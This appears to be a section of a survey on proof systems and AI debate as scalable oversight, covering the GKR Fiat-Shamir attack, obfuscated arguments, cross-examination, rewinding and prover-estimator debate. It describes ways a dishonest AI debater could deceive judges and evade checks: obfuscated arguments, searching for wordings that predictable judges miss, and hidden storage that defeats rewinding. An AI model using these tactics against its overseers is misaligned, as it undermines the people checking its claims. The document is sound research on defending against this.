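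The system uses an interactive proof called the GKR protocol to check a computation layer by layer, starting from the output. In the simplest version of the attack, a program outputs two numbers and the prover falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier treats any pair of outputs as the heights of a straight line at X = 0 and X = 1. It picks a random point r, and the rest of the protocol checks only whether the line through the true outputs has the claimed height at r.

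The claimed outputs, 0 and 0, give a line with height 0 everywhere. If the true outputs are γ and γ − 1, their line is γ − X, which has height 0 only at X = γ. For example, outputs of 7 and 6 give the line 7 − X, so the false claim passes only if r = 7. If the verifier chooses r at random from about 2^128 values, this almost never happens.

Under the Fiat–Shamir method, r is a hash of three things: a short digest of the program, the claimed output, and the prover's commitment to its witness. The attacker also chooses the program, so it writes one that computes the same hash, γ, and outputs γ and γ − 1. Then r always equals γ, and the verifier always accepts. The claim is false for every witness, because γ and γ − 1 can't both be 0.

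The program needs its own digest to compute the hash, but writing the digest into the program would change the digest, so the attacker supplies it as the witness instead.

The attack works with any hash function that the programs under proof can compute. It needs no repeated attempts and no weakness in the hash function. The security proof in the random oracle model did not cover this case. Arnon and Yogev (2025) explain in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that the proof assumes the program has no access to the oracle, whereas a real hash function is a small piece of code that any program can include.

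In an extended version of the attack, Khovratovich and colleagues can turn almost any program into another that computes the same function, but for which they can "prove" any output. An auditor who confirmed that the new program gives the right answer on every input would still miss the problem.

Khovratovich and colleagues reported the attack to Polyhedra, which added protections to its deployed system, Expander. The attack does not carry over directly to Micali's construction. They point out that it depends on the prover not committing to the full record of the computation, and Micali's prover does commit to it. They caution that other systems might still be vulnerable. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, has since broken variants of two other systems, Spartan and Aurora. In these variants, a program generates the statement to be proved.

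As a defence, Khovratovich and colleagues suggest limiting the programs so that they cannot compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev call this "highly impractical", because designers make hash functions simple and build proof systems for large, complex programs. They instead make the prover solve a puzzle derived from its first message and include the solution in the hash. To predict r, a program would have to solve the puzzle itself, which takes more computation than the system allows it, while the verifier only has to check the solution. They prove this secure for three-message protocols in a model where programs can also query the oracle, but they do not rule out attacks that exploit the hash function's code in some other way. Fenzi proves that computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program stops his own attack.

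Cryptographers disagree about how much the attack matters in practice. Khovratovich and colleagues find it "very concerning". *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the vulnerable cases "highly contrived" and practical attacks unlikely. The attacker must choose or alter the program, which many applications would not allow. But the problem is no longer confined to artificial examples, because a company had to change a system already in use.

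### Judges with predictable questions

A debate judge can have the same weakness if a debater can predict what the judge will ask. This could happen if the judge is an AI model that the debater can run privately, or if the judge follows a fixed rule for choosing which steps of a case to check.

Suppose a judge's questions depend on the exact wording of a case and expose a bad case 99.9% of the time. A debater that can predict the questions needs to try only about 1,000 wordings, on average, to find one that the questions don't expose. Training could have the same effect without any deliberate search by the model, because it rewards any wording that draws harmless questions. The GKR attack shows that a debater might do even better by building its case around the rule that determines the questions, and a lower error rate would not help against that.

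Kilian's order of messages prevents both problems. The debater first commits to its whole case, and the judge then chooses its questions using fresh randomness that the debater could not have seen. This takes little effort in a live debate but is harder to arrange for a written case that other people will check later. There, the chance of missing a flaw must be so small that a flawed case is unlikely to pass even after as many private attempts as the debater can make.

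## What changes in debate when the debaters' computation is limited?

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, and the prime-counting debate shows that the honest one may need it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out more generally that the honest side can have a winning strategy that nobody is able to find.

Later theorems therefore limit the debaters' computation. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limits only the honest debater. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) limits both debaters to roughly equal amounts of computation.

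| | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Where the honest debater can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | unlimited | unlimited | every problem in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | limited | unlimited | problems where it can write out the whole computation in steps a person could check |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | limited | limited, about equally | arguments that small errors in the sub-claims do not overturn |

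### Doubly-efficient debate

A debate is *doubly efficient* if the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge does far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the task as a program that runs for T steps. The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps may call for human judgement. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of opinion, so they model the person who decides as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, and only the judge asks a real person.

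Suppose Alice claims that the program outputs "yes" and Bob disagrees. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the full record of the run, including her predictions of the human judgements.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, and checks it, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

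If Alice's claim is true, she can run the program and record each step correctly, which leaves Bob no wrong step to name. If her claim is false, her record must contain a wrong step, because a correct record would end in "no". To find it, Bob runs the program himself and names the first step where her record differs from his.

The verifier in Kilian's protocol needs a PCP because it has no opposing debater to tell it where to look for an error. In a debate, Alice doesn't have to encode her record as a PCP, because Bob can point to a single wrong step among a million, and she then loses.

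For a program of T steps, each debater does O(T log T) work. The factor T comes from running the program once, and the logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in the record. For a program of a million steps, the logarithm is about 20. This protocol needs at most one human judgement, whether the program takes a thousand steps or a billion.

The judge must be able to open one part of the record without reading the rest. If the judge has to read everything the debaters write, the debaters can instead repeatedly halve the program's run, as in the prime-counting debate, with Alice describing the program's state at each midpoint. Here Bob can always tell which half is wrong, because he has enough compute to run the program. The judge's work then also grows with the program's memory use.

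Real people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for noisy judgements, in which Alice states a probability for each answer. If she says that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in a study and Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with her figure. A thousand predictions that are each slightly off could together change the outcome, so the theorem assumes that if every probability shifts by at most ε, the program's chance of outputting "yes" shifts by less than Kε, for some fixed number K.

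The number of human judgements then grows with K² rather than with T, which is no improvement for a delicate program, in which K is as large as the square root of T. The constants in the published proof are also so large that, even for K = 1, the judge would collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. The theorem is therefore much more informative about how the number of judgements grows than about how many a real debate would need.

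Both versions require the honest debater to win against every possible opponent, including one with unlimited computation. The honest debater must win every time if judgements are consistent and at least 60% of the time if they are noisy, and the debaters can repeat the noisy debate to make the result more reliable. This is statistical soundness, as in an ordinary interactive proof. Bob can find a wrong step by running the program once, however long Alice spent choosing it.

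Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a setting in which lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the theorem supports that claim for the tasks it covers. But it is not evidence that limiting a liar's computation makes debate safer, because the liar would lose even without the limit. Unlike an argument system, this protocol does not depend on a problem being hard to solve.

The theorem also covers tasks in which Alice must first find a solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each step. She states the solution and then writes out the record of checking it. As in most argument systems, the honest side is assumed to start with the solution, called the witness, and the theorem does not count the work of finding it.

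### When the record is too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate saves the judge's time but not the debaters'. The honest debater has to write out all T steps of a version of the computation that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer in advance any criticism a reviewer might make.

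A model may be able to find an answer much faster than it can justify that answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) considers a model that has learned a rule of thumb from its training data. The model can apply the rule quickly, but a justification that people could check might be as long as the training data.

Human judgement may be able to imitate a model's reasoning with only a polynomial slowdown, but the human version could still be too long for any debater to write down. Most theorists accept some form of the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that any computation can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, the thesis applies to them. But Brown-Cohen argues that the polynomial might be n^100, in which case the human version would have 10^100 steps even for n = 10.

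*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents this gap with two oracles. The human oracle answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debater oracle represents the model's own rules of thumb, and it can answer every question the human oracle can, plus some others. The paper assumes that a program that queries only the human oracle can work out any answer of the debater oracle, but needs many more steps to do so.

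Suppose a computation takes 1,000 steps, each of which uses the debater oracle, and that each of those answers expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check. The full human version has a million steps. A *depth-two protocol* tries to avoid writing it all out:

1. Alice writes the short record, with 1,000 answers from the debater oracle.
2. Bob names one answer that he thinks is wrong.
3. Alice expands that answer into 1,000 human-checkable steps.
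4. Bob names one of those steps.
5. The judge checks it, with at most one question to a person.

Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four layers of the same kind, she would write 4,000 steps instead of a trillion. The original debate proposal was meant to provide this saving.

The protocol fails at step 2 because the debater oracle can also answer "I don't know". Alice can build her record out of questions that get this reply and fill in the answers herself. If just one of her 1,000 answers is wrong, her conclusion may be false, but Bob doesn't know which answer to challenge. He can expand all 1,000, which takes a million steps and cancels the saving, or guess, with a one in a thousand chance of finding the error. If he guesses wrong, everything Alice writes in step 3 can be true, so she wins.

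### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument splits the case for a false claim into so many steps that neither debater can feasibly find the flaw, even though both may know one exists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the honest debater can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the answer that a full examination would give.

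Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement P that neither debater can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

- P is true.
- If P is true, then F is true.

The claims "P" and "if P, then F" together imply F, which is false, so one of them must be wrong. If P is false, the first claim is wrong and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If P is true, only the second claim is wrong. Bob knows all this, but he can't tell which claim to attack without knowing whether P is true.

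Alice can defend each claim in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, F rests on 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, so Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it by guessing. In ordinary language, Alice uses a looser version of this strategy. She looks for a relevant sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong.

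Alice does not know where the flaw is either. The only thing she is hiding from Bob is her knowledge that the conclusion is false, so it is difficult to catch her in a contradiction.

If the judge rejects long arguments because nobody can settle their steps, some honest arguments will lose, since these can also be long and a single error could ruin many of them. A liar can attack an honest argument of 1,024 steps by insisting that it contains a flaw that she can't locate. But if the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent fails to show a flaw, obfuscated arguments will win. Checking a few steps at random will rarely help the judge distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, because nearly all the steps are correct in both.

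Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater's computation is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debater could have checked in full. They put the limit at the complexity class MA, the problems for which a prover can send one message that a verifier checks in polynomial time using random choices. MA is a randomised version of NP, and most theorists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE. Doubly-efficient debate, published three years later, covers about the same range of problems. Its noisy version handles problems in MA, extended to allow questions to a human judge, and improves on a plain written proof mainly by saving the judge's time.

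### What happened in debates between people

The theoretical worry predated 2020, but Barnes and Christiano added a report that people could produce such arguments in ordinary debates. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how their team at OpenAI began these experiments in 2019, with people standing in for AI models. Two debaters who understood a physics question argued before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

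The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes.

In the first debates, the debaters wrote freely, and dishonest ones often dodged questions or drew attention away from the weak parts of their case. These debates did not work reliably even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In later debates, each side had to support its answer with two to four short claims. The debaters took one disputed claim into the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round.

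Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguity. One of them used "the iceberg" to mean the ice with its air bubble in one part of an argument and the ice alone in another. The team then added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when it made the ambiguous statement. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. People can't be copied, so when an answer surprised the human debaters, they replayed the debate from the earlier point.

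The team found no such fix for obfuscated arguments. In one early case, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the two jets must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the error.

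By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The honest arguments did not look clearly different. Some already contained around 30 claims each when the debaters had written out less than half of them. The largest disagreement over a final claim was between near certainty and 96% confidence. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics to favour the honest side.

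This evidence is suggestive but thin. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They had written some of these arguments and judged from reading them that a practised debater could get good at producing them. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes also thought that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious to someone with a feel for the subject, but that a judge would have no such instinct about quantum physics.

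In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further and interpret the experiments as a sign that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. The human debates make that plausible, but they involved a few skilled people who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the rules. The experiments did not test what a model would learn if rewarded for winning.

A counting example from Barnes and colleagues shows that obfuscation does not require deep subject matter. Suppose both debaters know how many objects of some kind lie in a large range. They can count very small parts of the range exactly, but have only good estimates for larger parts. Alice overstates the total by eight. When she splits the range in half, she adjusts her estimates for the two halves to add up to her false total, which spreads the excess between them. Bob can't tell which half is worse, because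 the excess is smaller than the error in his own estimates. Each time he picks a half at random, he loses about half of the remaining excess. If it takes 13 halvings to reach a part small enough to count, he has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding anything wrong there.

### The factoring example

The standard example of an obfuscated argument comes from cryptography. Someone picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. The debaters must say whether N is prime. Alice says it is. She divides the numbers from 2 to N − 1 into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. If all these claims were true, N would be prime.

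For example, the only factors of 2,173 besides 1 and itself are 41 and 53. If Alice uses intervals of ten numbers, she makes 218 claims, and only the two about 41–50 and 51–60 are false. With wider intervals, both factors might fall into the same one, and only one claim would be false. For any product of two primes, at most two claims are false.

Bob can find 41 by trying a few small numbers. Now let N be RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, whose factors are not publicly known. Alice can still write "no factor here" beside every interval with almost no work. Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it again, and they continue until one number is left. The judge then only has to check whether that number divides N. If Bob guesses at every stage, his chance of ending at one of the two factors is about 2 in N.

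Bob can do no better than guess unless he can factor N. If he could reliably tell which half of a range contained a factor, he could find one by answering that question about 2,000 times. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only if nobody can factor numbers of this size. Alice cannot find the factors either, so her advantage does not come from greater knowledge or computing power.

Yet testing whether a number is prime is easy. If N is an odd prime, 2^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 2,173 the remainder is 1,636, so 2,173 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 41 and 53. The Miller–Rabin test builds on the same idea and also catches the rare composite numbers that pass this simple check. It takes a computer very little time, even for a number as long as RSA-2048.

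Filan raised this point with Barnes, who agreed that it matters. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument if he can make a better one. He can show the judge the result of the test and a proof that the test is correct. Alice might reply that his proof contains a mistake she can't locate, but the proof is fairly short, and someone who looked for a mistake would probably find it if there were one. Failing to find a factor of a 617-digit number, by contrast, is hardly evidence that it has none. Barnes and Christiano say they do not expect this particular question to defeat a real debate.

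So the easy test removes the threat to debates about prime numbers, provided that the rules let Bob present his own case and the judge can follow it. It does not repair the recursive protocol, in which Bob must win by finding a false step in Alice's argument. The example is worth studying because Bob knows from the test that N is composite and that Alice's argument is wrong, but he still cannot show the judge where the error is. If he had no such test, neither debater would know that N is composite, and nobody could blame the debate for failing to reveal it.

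How much this matters for other questions depends on how often an honest debater has a second argument as short and convincing as the primality test. An expert's real reason may be an intuition, built up over many examples, that a layperson cannot check. However, a reader's comment below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread its error thinly over many steps, and suggests that this may be possible only in circumstances that researchers could learn to recognise. Factoring has a special feature of this kind, since Bob can easily multiply two primes of his own and challenge Alice to say where the product's factors lie.

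## Why does a hard problem protect the verifier in an argument system but the liar in a debate?

In an argument system, convincing proofs of false claims exist, but the verifier is safe as long as nobody can feasibly find one. In a debate over an obfuscated argument, the hard thing to find is the flaw in the liar's case, so the honest debater loses unless someone can find it.

Four differences explain this reversal. The comparison is an interpretation of the published protocols, and no single paper proves it.

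| | Kilian's protocol | Debate over an obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who must solve the hard problem | the liar, who needs a collision | the honest debater, who needs the flaw |
| Where a false case is wrong | almost everywhere, because of the PCP format | in one or two steps out of many |
| What holds the liar to one story | the Merkle root | questions to fresh copies of the liar |
| What a winning prover must have | a witness | no evidence for its sub-claims |

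### Who has to solve the problem

In Kilian's protocol, the verifier sets the problem by drawing a fresh hash key at random, and a prover who wants to cheat has to find a collision for that key. If the designer worries that collisions might be too easy to find, they can use a longer hash output, which makes collisions harder to find and gives the honest prover only a little more work.

In an obfuscated argument, the liar, Alice, sets the problem. She decides how to split her claim into steps, so she can look for a split whose flaw is hard to find. She doesn't have to solve anything herself, but Bob has to find the flaw.

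A limit on computation can therefore stop the liar in an argument system and the honest debater in a debate. In the earlier 134-megabyte example of Kilian's protocol, the honest prover computes about 2^30 hashes, while a cheating prover needs about 2^128 to find a collision, so any limit between those two figures stops only the cheating prover. In the factoring debate, Alice needs almost no computation to lie, while Bob has to factor a 617-digit number to expose her, so any limit between those two amounts stops only Bob.

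A faster factoring algorithm would also have opposite effects in the two settings. The commitments of Brassard and colleagues are safe only while factoring is hard, so the algorithm would let Peggy deceive Vic. In the debate, it would let Bob find the false interval and win.

The two mathematical arguments also have the same form, with the liar and the honest party exchanging roles. The security proof for Kilian's protocol shows how to use a successful liar to find collisions, so no such liar exists if collisions are hard to find. An honest debater who reliably won the factoring debate could likewise be used to factor numbers, so if factoring is hard, there is no such debater.

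Adding a second debater does not by itself cause the reversal. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a debate whose honest opponent works efficiently can be reduced to an argument system with one prover and the same guarantees. Intuitively, the verifier could run the honest opponent's program itself, although it would then have to do the opponent's work too. The result does not cover obfuscated arguments, because no efficient program for the honest opponent is known.

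### How widely errors spread

Suppose a case has a million steps and the judge, with no idea where a flaw might be, checks 120 of them at random.

| False steps in a million | Chance that 120 random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.0001 |
| 2 | about 0.0002 |
| 10,000 (1%) | about 0.7 |
| 100,000 (10%) | about 0.999997 |

Obfuscated arguments belong in the first two rows. In the earlier example of Kilian's protocol, the verifier also reads 120 places, but the PCP format cuts its chance of missing a false claim to about one in a trillion.

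Against an obfuscated argument, the judge has neither a format that spreads the error nor an opponent who knows where it is.

The first two rows are also optimistic, since they assume that the judge can recognise a false step by reading it. If Alice divides the numbers below RSA-2048 into a million intervals, each interval still contains more than 10^600 numbers. Even a judge who happened to pick the right interval could not tell that it contained a factor, and the debaters would have to keep splitting it.

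Barnes and Christiano recognised in 2020 that random checks suffice if an argument is small enough to search or is robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless many of its steps are wrong. A PCP gives this robustness to any computation that can be written as formulas. Human judgement can't be written that way, so a debate needs arguments that are already robust.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates the difference with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one of them is enough to make the claim false, and Bob's chance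 falls to one in 50.

The paper addresses this with a rule that Alice loses if Bob shows that her case depends too delicately on individual sub-claims. A liar must then make a claim with a wide margin, which requires many false statements. The rule also excludes honest cases with narrow margins, even when every step is correct.

Robustness at one level is still weaker than a PCP. A debate may have to split a claim several times before a person can judge it, and Bob must pick a false sub-claim each time. If his chance is one in four at each of five levels, he picks a false sub-claim at every level in only one of 1,024 debates on average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable for any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. A PCP avoids it by encoding the whole computation at once.

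### Holding a debater to one story

A random check is useful only if the liar cannot change the answer after seeing the question. In Kilian's protocol, the Merkle root prevents such a change.

Cross-examination, the rule that let human debaters question a saved copy of their opponent, does a similar job in debate. In the version Barnes and colleagues described, the debater can ask a question of up to 200 characters about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The rest of the questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

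A liar whose copies cannot communicate must either settle every detail in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers, as Barnes and colleagues put it. Suppose Bob is testing Alice's earlier claim that there are 173 primes below 1,024, which is one too many. He asks one copy how many are below 512 and another how many are above. If the copies give the true counts, 97 and 75, the total contradicts Alice's claim. If they answer 97 and 76, the total fits, but Alice has now given a specific false count for the upper half, which Bob can attack.

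Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) formally defined the rule as access to independent copies of each debater. A developer could run several copies of one model or, with fewer resources, query a single model with the earlier messages removed from its context. The rule also reduces the judge's work, which then grows with the length of a single question instead of the amount of memory the program uses. Ignoring constant factors, this reduction is more than a millionfold for a program that uses a gigabyte of memory and asks questions of a few hundred characters.

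Barnes and colleagues report that if the debaters have unlimited computation, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose witnesses may be exponentially long. Cross-examination works even when the witness is too long for anyone to write down, because each copy has to answer only about the part Bob asks about.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of commitment. The prover is an AI model running on a machine that the verifier controls. The model works out a long encoded proof but does not send it. The verifier then saves the model's state and restores it before every question. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the saved model acts like a fixed string, with exactly one answer for each position.

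Kilian's security proof used rewinding only as a thought experiment. Here the verifier actually rewinds the prover, and needs no hash function or unproven assumption. The commitment holds even against a prover with unlimited computation.

Rewinding can also make the prover faster. When Guan and colleagues used it to replace the Merkle trees in Flock, a fast published proof system, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from a lower security setting. A prover that computes its own questions by hashing can retry in private, so Flock aims to make cheating take about 2^128 steps. A rewound prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees, so an error probability of about 2^−40 is acceptable.

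Rewinding depends on complete control of the model's memory. Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the prover has storage that the verifier does not rewind. A model that could save notes to a file, for example, could adapt later answers to earlier questions. The saved state must also include the model's source of randomness. Otherwise two copies might disagree by chance, and an honest debater could look inconsistent under cross-examination.

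Neither a Merkle root nor a fresh copy of Alice reveals the flaw in a consistent story. In the factoring debate, Alice's whole story is the rule "no interval contains a factor". Every copy can follow this rule without communicating, so Bob will never find two answers that conflict. When Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, they listed as their next problem arguments too big for either debater to understand.

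The protocol of Guan and colleagues catches a fixed false story only because they restrict it to robust computations. In their test, a program queried an image classifier up to 67 million times and took a majority vote of the answers. About 30% of the answers would have had to be false to make the result wrong, so the verifier could keep the chance of error below one in a trillion by checking about 76 of them. If one false answer in 67 million had been enough to change the result, the verifier would have had to check nearly all of them. This was a simple test, because the verifier could have estimated the majority vote by sampling, without a prover.

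### What a winning prover has to know

Kilian's protocol also has knowledge soundness, so a prover that convinces the verifier must hold a witness. Chen and colleagues use this property to check computations that depend on human judgement. Their prover commits to a list of questions and answers, then proves that it knows a list that matches the commitment and leads to the claimed result.

A debater doesn't have to know anything comparable. Suppose Alice uses Barnes and Christiano's recipe to defend a false claim with 1,024 sub-claims, one of them false. An extractor that questioned her repeatedly could collect all 1,024 statements but no evidence for them. If she had to hold evidence for each one, her case would fail, because the false one has no genuine proof.

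A judge could require such evidence, but then many honest debaters would lose too. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

A strict demand for evidence therefore limits debate to the problems that doubly-efficient debate already covers, where the honest side can write out the full record. Under a milder test, Alice would only have to show that she can correctly settle sub-claims of the kind she relies on, without justifying each answer to a layperson.

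### Using planted problems against the liar

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, explores a test of this kind, but not every obfuscated argument needs one. In a reply to a reader, one author suggests that weak versions are common, such as when Alice offers the best answer she has found so far and knows that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can usually win such a debate with more computing resources. The judge could therefore run the debate twice, giving the extra resources to a different side each time, and see whether the result changes.

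Factoring is different because there is a very wide gap between knowing nothing and finding a factor, and a modest increase in resources doesn't help. The hope is that gaps this wide occur only in problems with extra structure that Bob can exploit. One such structure is a *trapdoor*, a secret that makes a hard problem easy for the person who created the problem. For example, anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of a number that nobody else can factor.

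*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* changes the recursive debate as follows:

1. Alice writes out her short record, including answers that only the debaters' own rules of thumb could supply.
2. Bob may challenge one of the answers, as before. Alternatively, he may create a new question of the same kind, together with a trapdoor that lets him answer it. He puts this question to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate.
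3. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may continue the debate on his own question. If it says "I don't know", he has to challenge an answer in the original record.

In a version of the factoring debate with small numbers, Bob secretly multiplies 47 by 61 to get 2,867, and asks the copy whether 2,867 has a factor between 41 and 50. The copy cannot factor the number, so it says "no", as Alice did for every interval of N. Bob continues the debate on this answer. He knows the factor, so he picks the right half at every split until only 47 is left, and the judge confirms that it divides 2,867.

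With numbers of realistic size, the hard problem now works against Alice, because Bob sets it and knows the solution, while her copy has to solve it.

The post gives two conditions for this to work in general:

- Bob can efficiently create a question together with a trapdoor, even though neither debater could answer the question without it.
- Alice cannot tell the planted questions from those that come up in real debates.

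The second condition matters because a copy that recognises a planted question can decline to answer it. If Bob chose his primes in an unusual way, the copy might notice and say, truthfully, that it doesn't know the answer. Being able to decline also protects an honest Alice, because otherwise Bob could beat her by planting a question much harder than anything in her record.

### Problems that nobody can plant

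The first condition fails for some problems. The post's counterexample is proof of work, the kind of puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve. Given a random string x, the task is to find a string w such that hashing x and w together gives an output that starts with, say, 80 zeros. The only known general method for a good hash function is to try one w after another, which takes about 2^80 attempts, or about 38 million years at a billion attempts per second.

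To plant such a question, Bob would need an x and a w that solves it. But finding even one such pair takes him just as long, whichever x he uses. He cannot start from the solution, because he cannot choose what the hash function outputs.

Alice could probably build an obfuscated argument from this problem. Suppose w can be any string of 100 bits and about one string in 2^80 should work, so there are roughly a million solutions. Alice claims that there are none, divides the strings into groups, and claims that each group contains no solution. Both debaters can be practically certain that she is wrong, but neither can find a solution, and Bob has no similar question to plant. This example extends the one in the post. As with factoring, Bob could still win if the rules let him present his own case, which here would be a short calculation of how many solutions to expect.

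The problem becomes plantable if it specifies a random target y as well as x, and the task is to find a w that makes the hash equal to y. Bob picks x and w at random, hashes them once, and announces the output as y. Nobody who hasn't seen w can feasibly distinguish this y from a random string.

The post suggests that the freedom to choose the output explains the difference. Other well-known hard problems offer a similar freedom. To build a logical formula with a known solution, Bob can choose values for the variables, then decide which variables to negate in each clause so that those values make it true. To plant a large group of points that are all connected to one another, he can draw a random network and add the connections missing from the group.

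But being able to choose an output does not guarantee that the resulting question looks natural. For an ordinary checking program, Bob can pick an input and a proposed solution, run the program and record the output. These questions may look quite different from those in real debates, and Alice's copy could then recognise them.

One attempt to get around this uses yes-or-no checks. Bob picks an input and a proposed solution at random. If the solution passes the check, he has a planted question. If it fails, he reverses the check so that the solution passes. Either way, he has a question with a known solution, but this helps only if the reversed questions also belong in the debate.

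The post shows why that is too much to ask. It is easy to decide whether a network, even a large one, contains a route of at most a given length between two points. The reversed check accepts routes longer than that, and deciding whether there is one that visits no point twice is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. A debate that had to include both questions would require honest debaters to solve problems that are probably infeasible for any computer.

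### The copy that answers "I don't know"

Even when Bob can plant perfect questions, Alice's copy may not have to answer them. A reader of the post asked why the copy couldn't say "I don't know" every time. The reader added that even a fresh copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of Bob's number, and so could behave differently. Under the rules above, Bob would then have to return to the original record, where he still can't find the flaw.

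Suppose Alice claims to have settled all 1,000 steps in her record, but her copies answer "I don't know" to 95 out of 100 planted questions. If the planted questions are as hard as those in the record, she probably could not have settled the record either. But Bob may have planted harder questions, in which case an honest Alice would give the same replies. A rule that punishes "I don't know" therefore lets Bob use hard questions against an honest debater, but without such a rule a liar can always avoid being caught by giving that answer.

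One of the post's authors replied that the protocol would need a "coupling argument", a proof that the two sets of questions are related in difficulty. Repeated refusals would then be evidence that Alice could not reliably know the answers she had given. The author conceded that they did not know how to state such an assumption usefully, and so could not make the protocol work.

The reply also mentioned a different protocol with better properties. A year after the post, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. He does not plant questions or have to find the flaw.

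## Can an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent?

In theory, an honest debater can do this if it only has to estimate how likely each step of the opponent's case is to be true, without naming the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built *prover-estimator debate* on this idea. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw in her case, she can't do that, so she can no longer win by hiding a flaw from both of them.

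Code reviewers already do something similar. A reviewer who can't find the bug in a long program can often still tell which parts are likely to contain it and ask for tests of those parts.

### The protocol, round by round

Everyone first agrees on a rule for how the answers to sub-claims settle a claim, such as "true if most of the sub-claims are true". The debate then runs as follows:

1. *Opening.* Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw picks "yes" with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she gets a small reward.
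2. *Challenge.* Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim, p, is too low, too high or about right.
3. *Split.* Alice breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
4. *Estimates.* Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. It may depend on the answers to earlier ones, so he can say, for example, that two sub-claims are probably true or false together.
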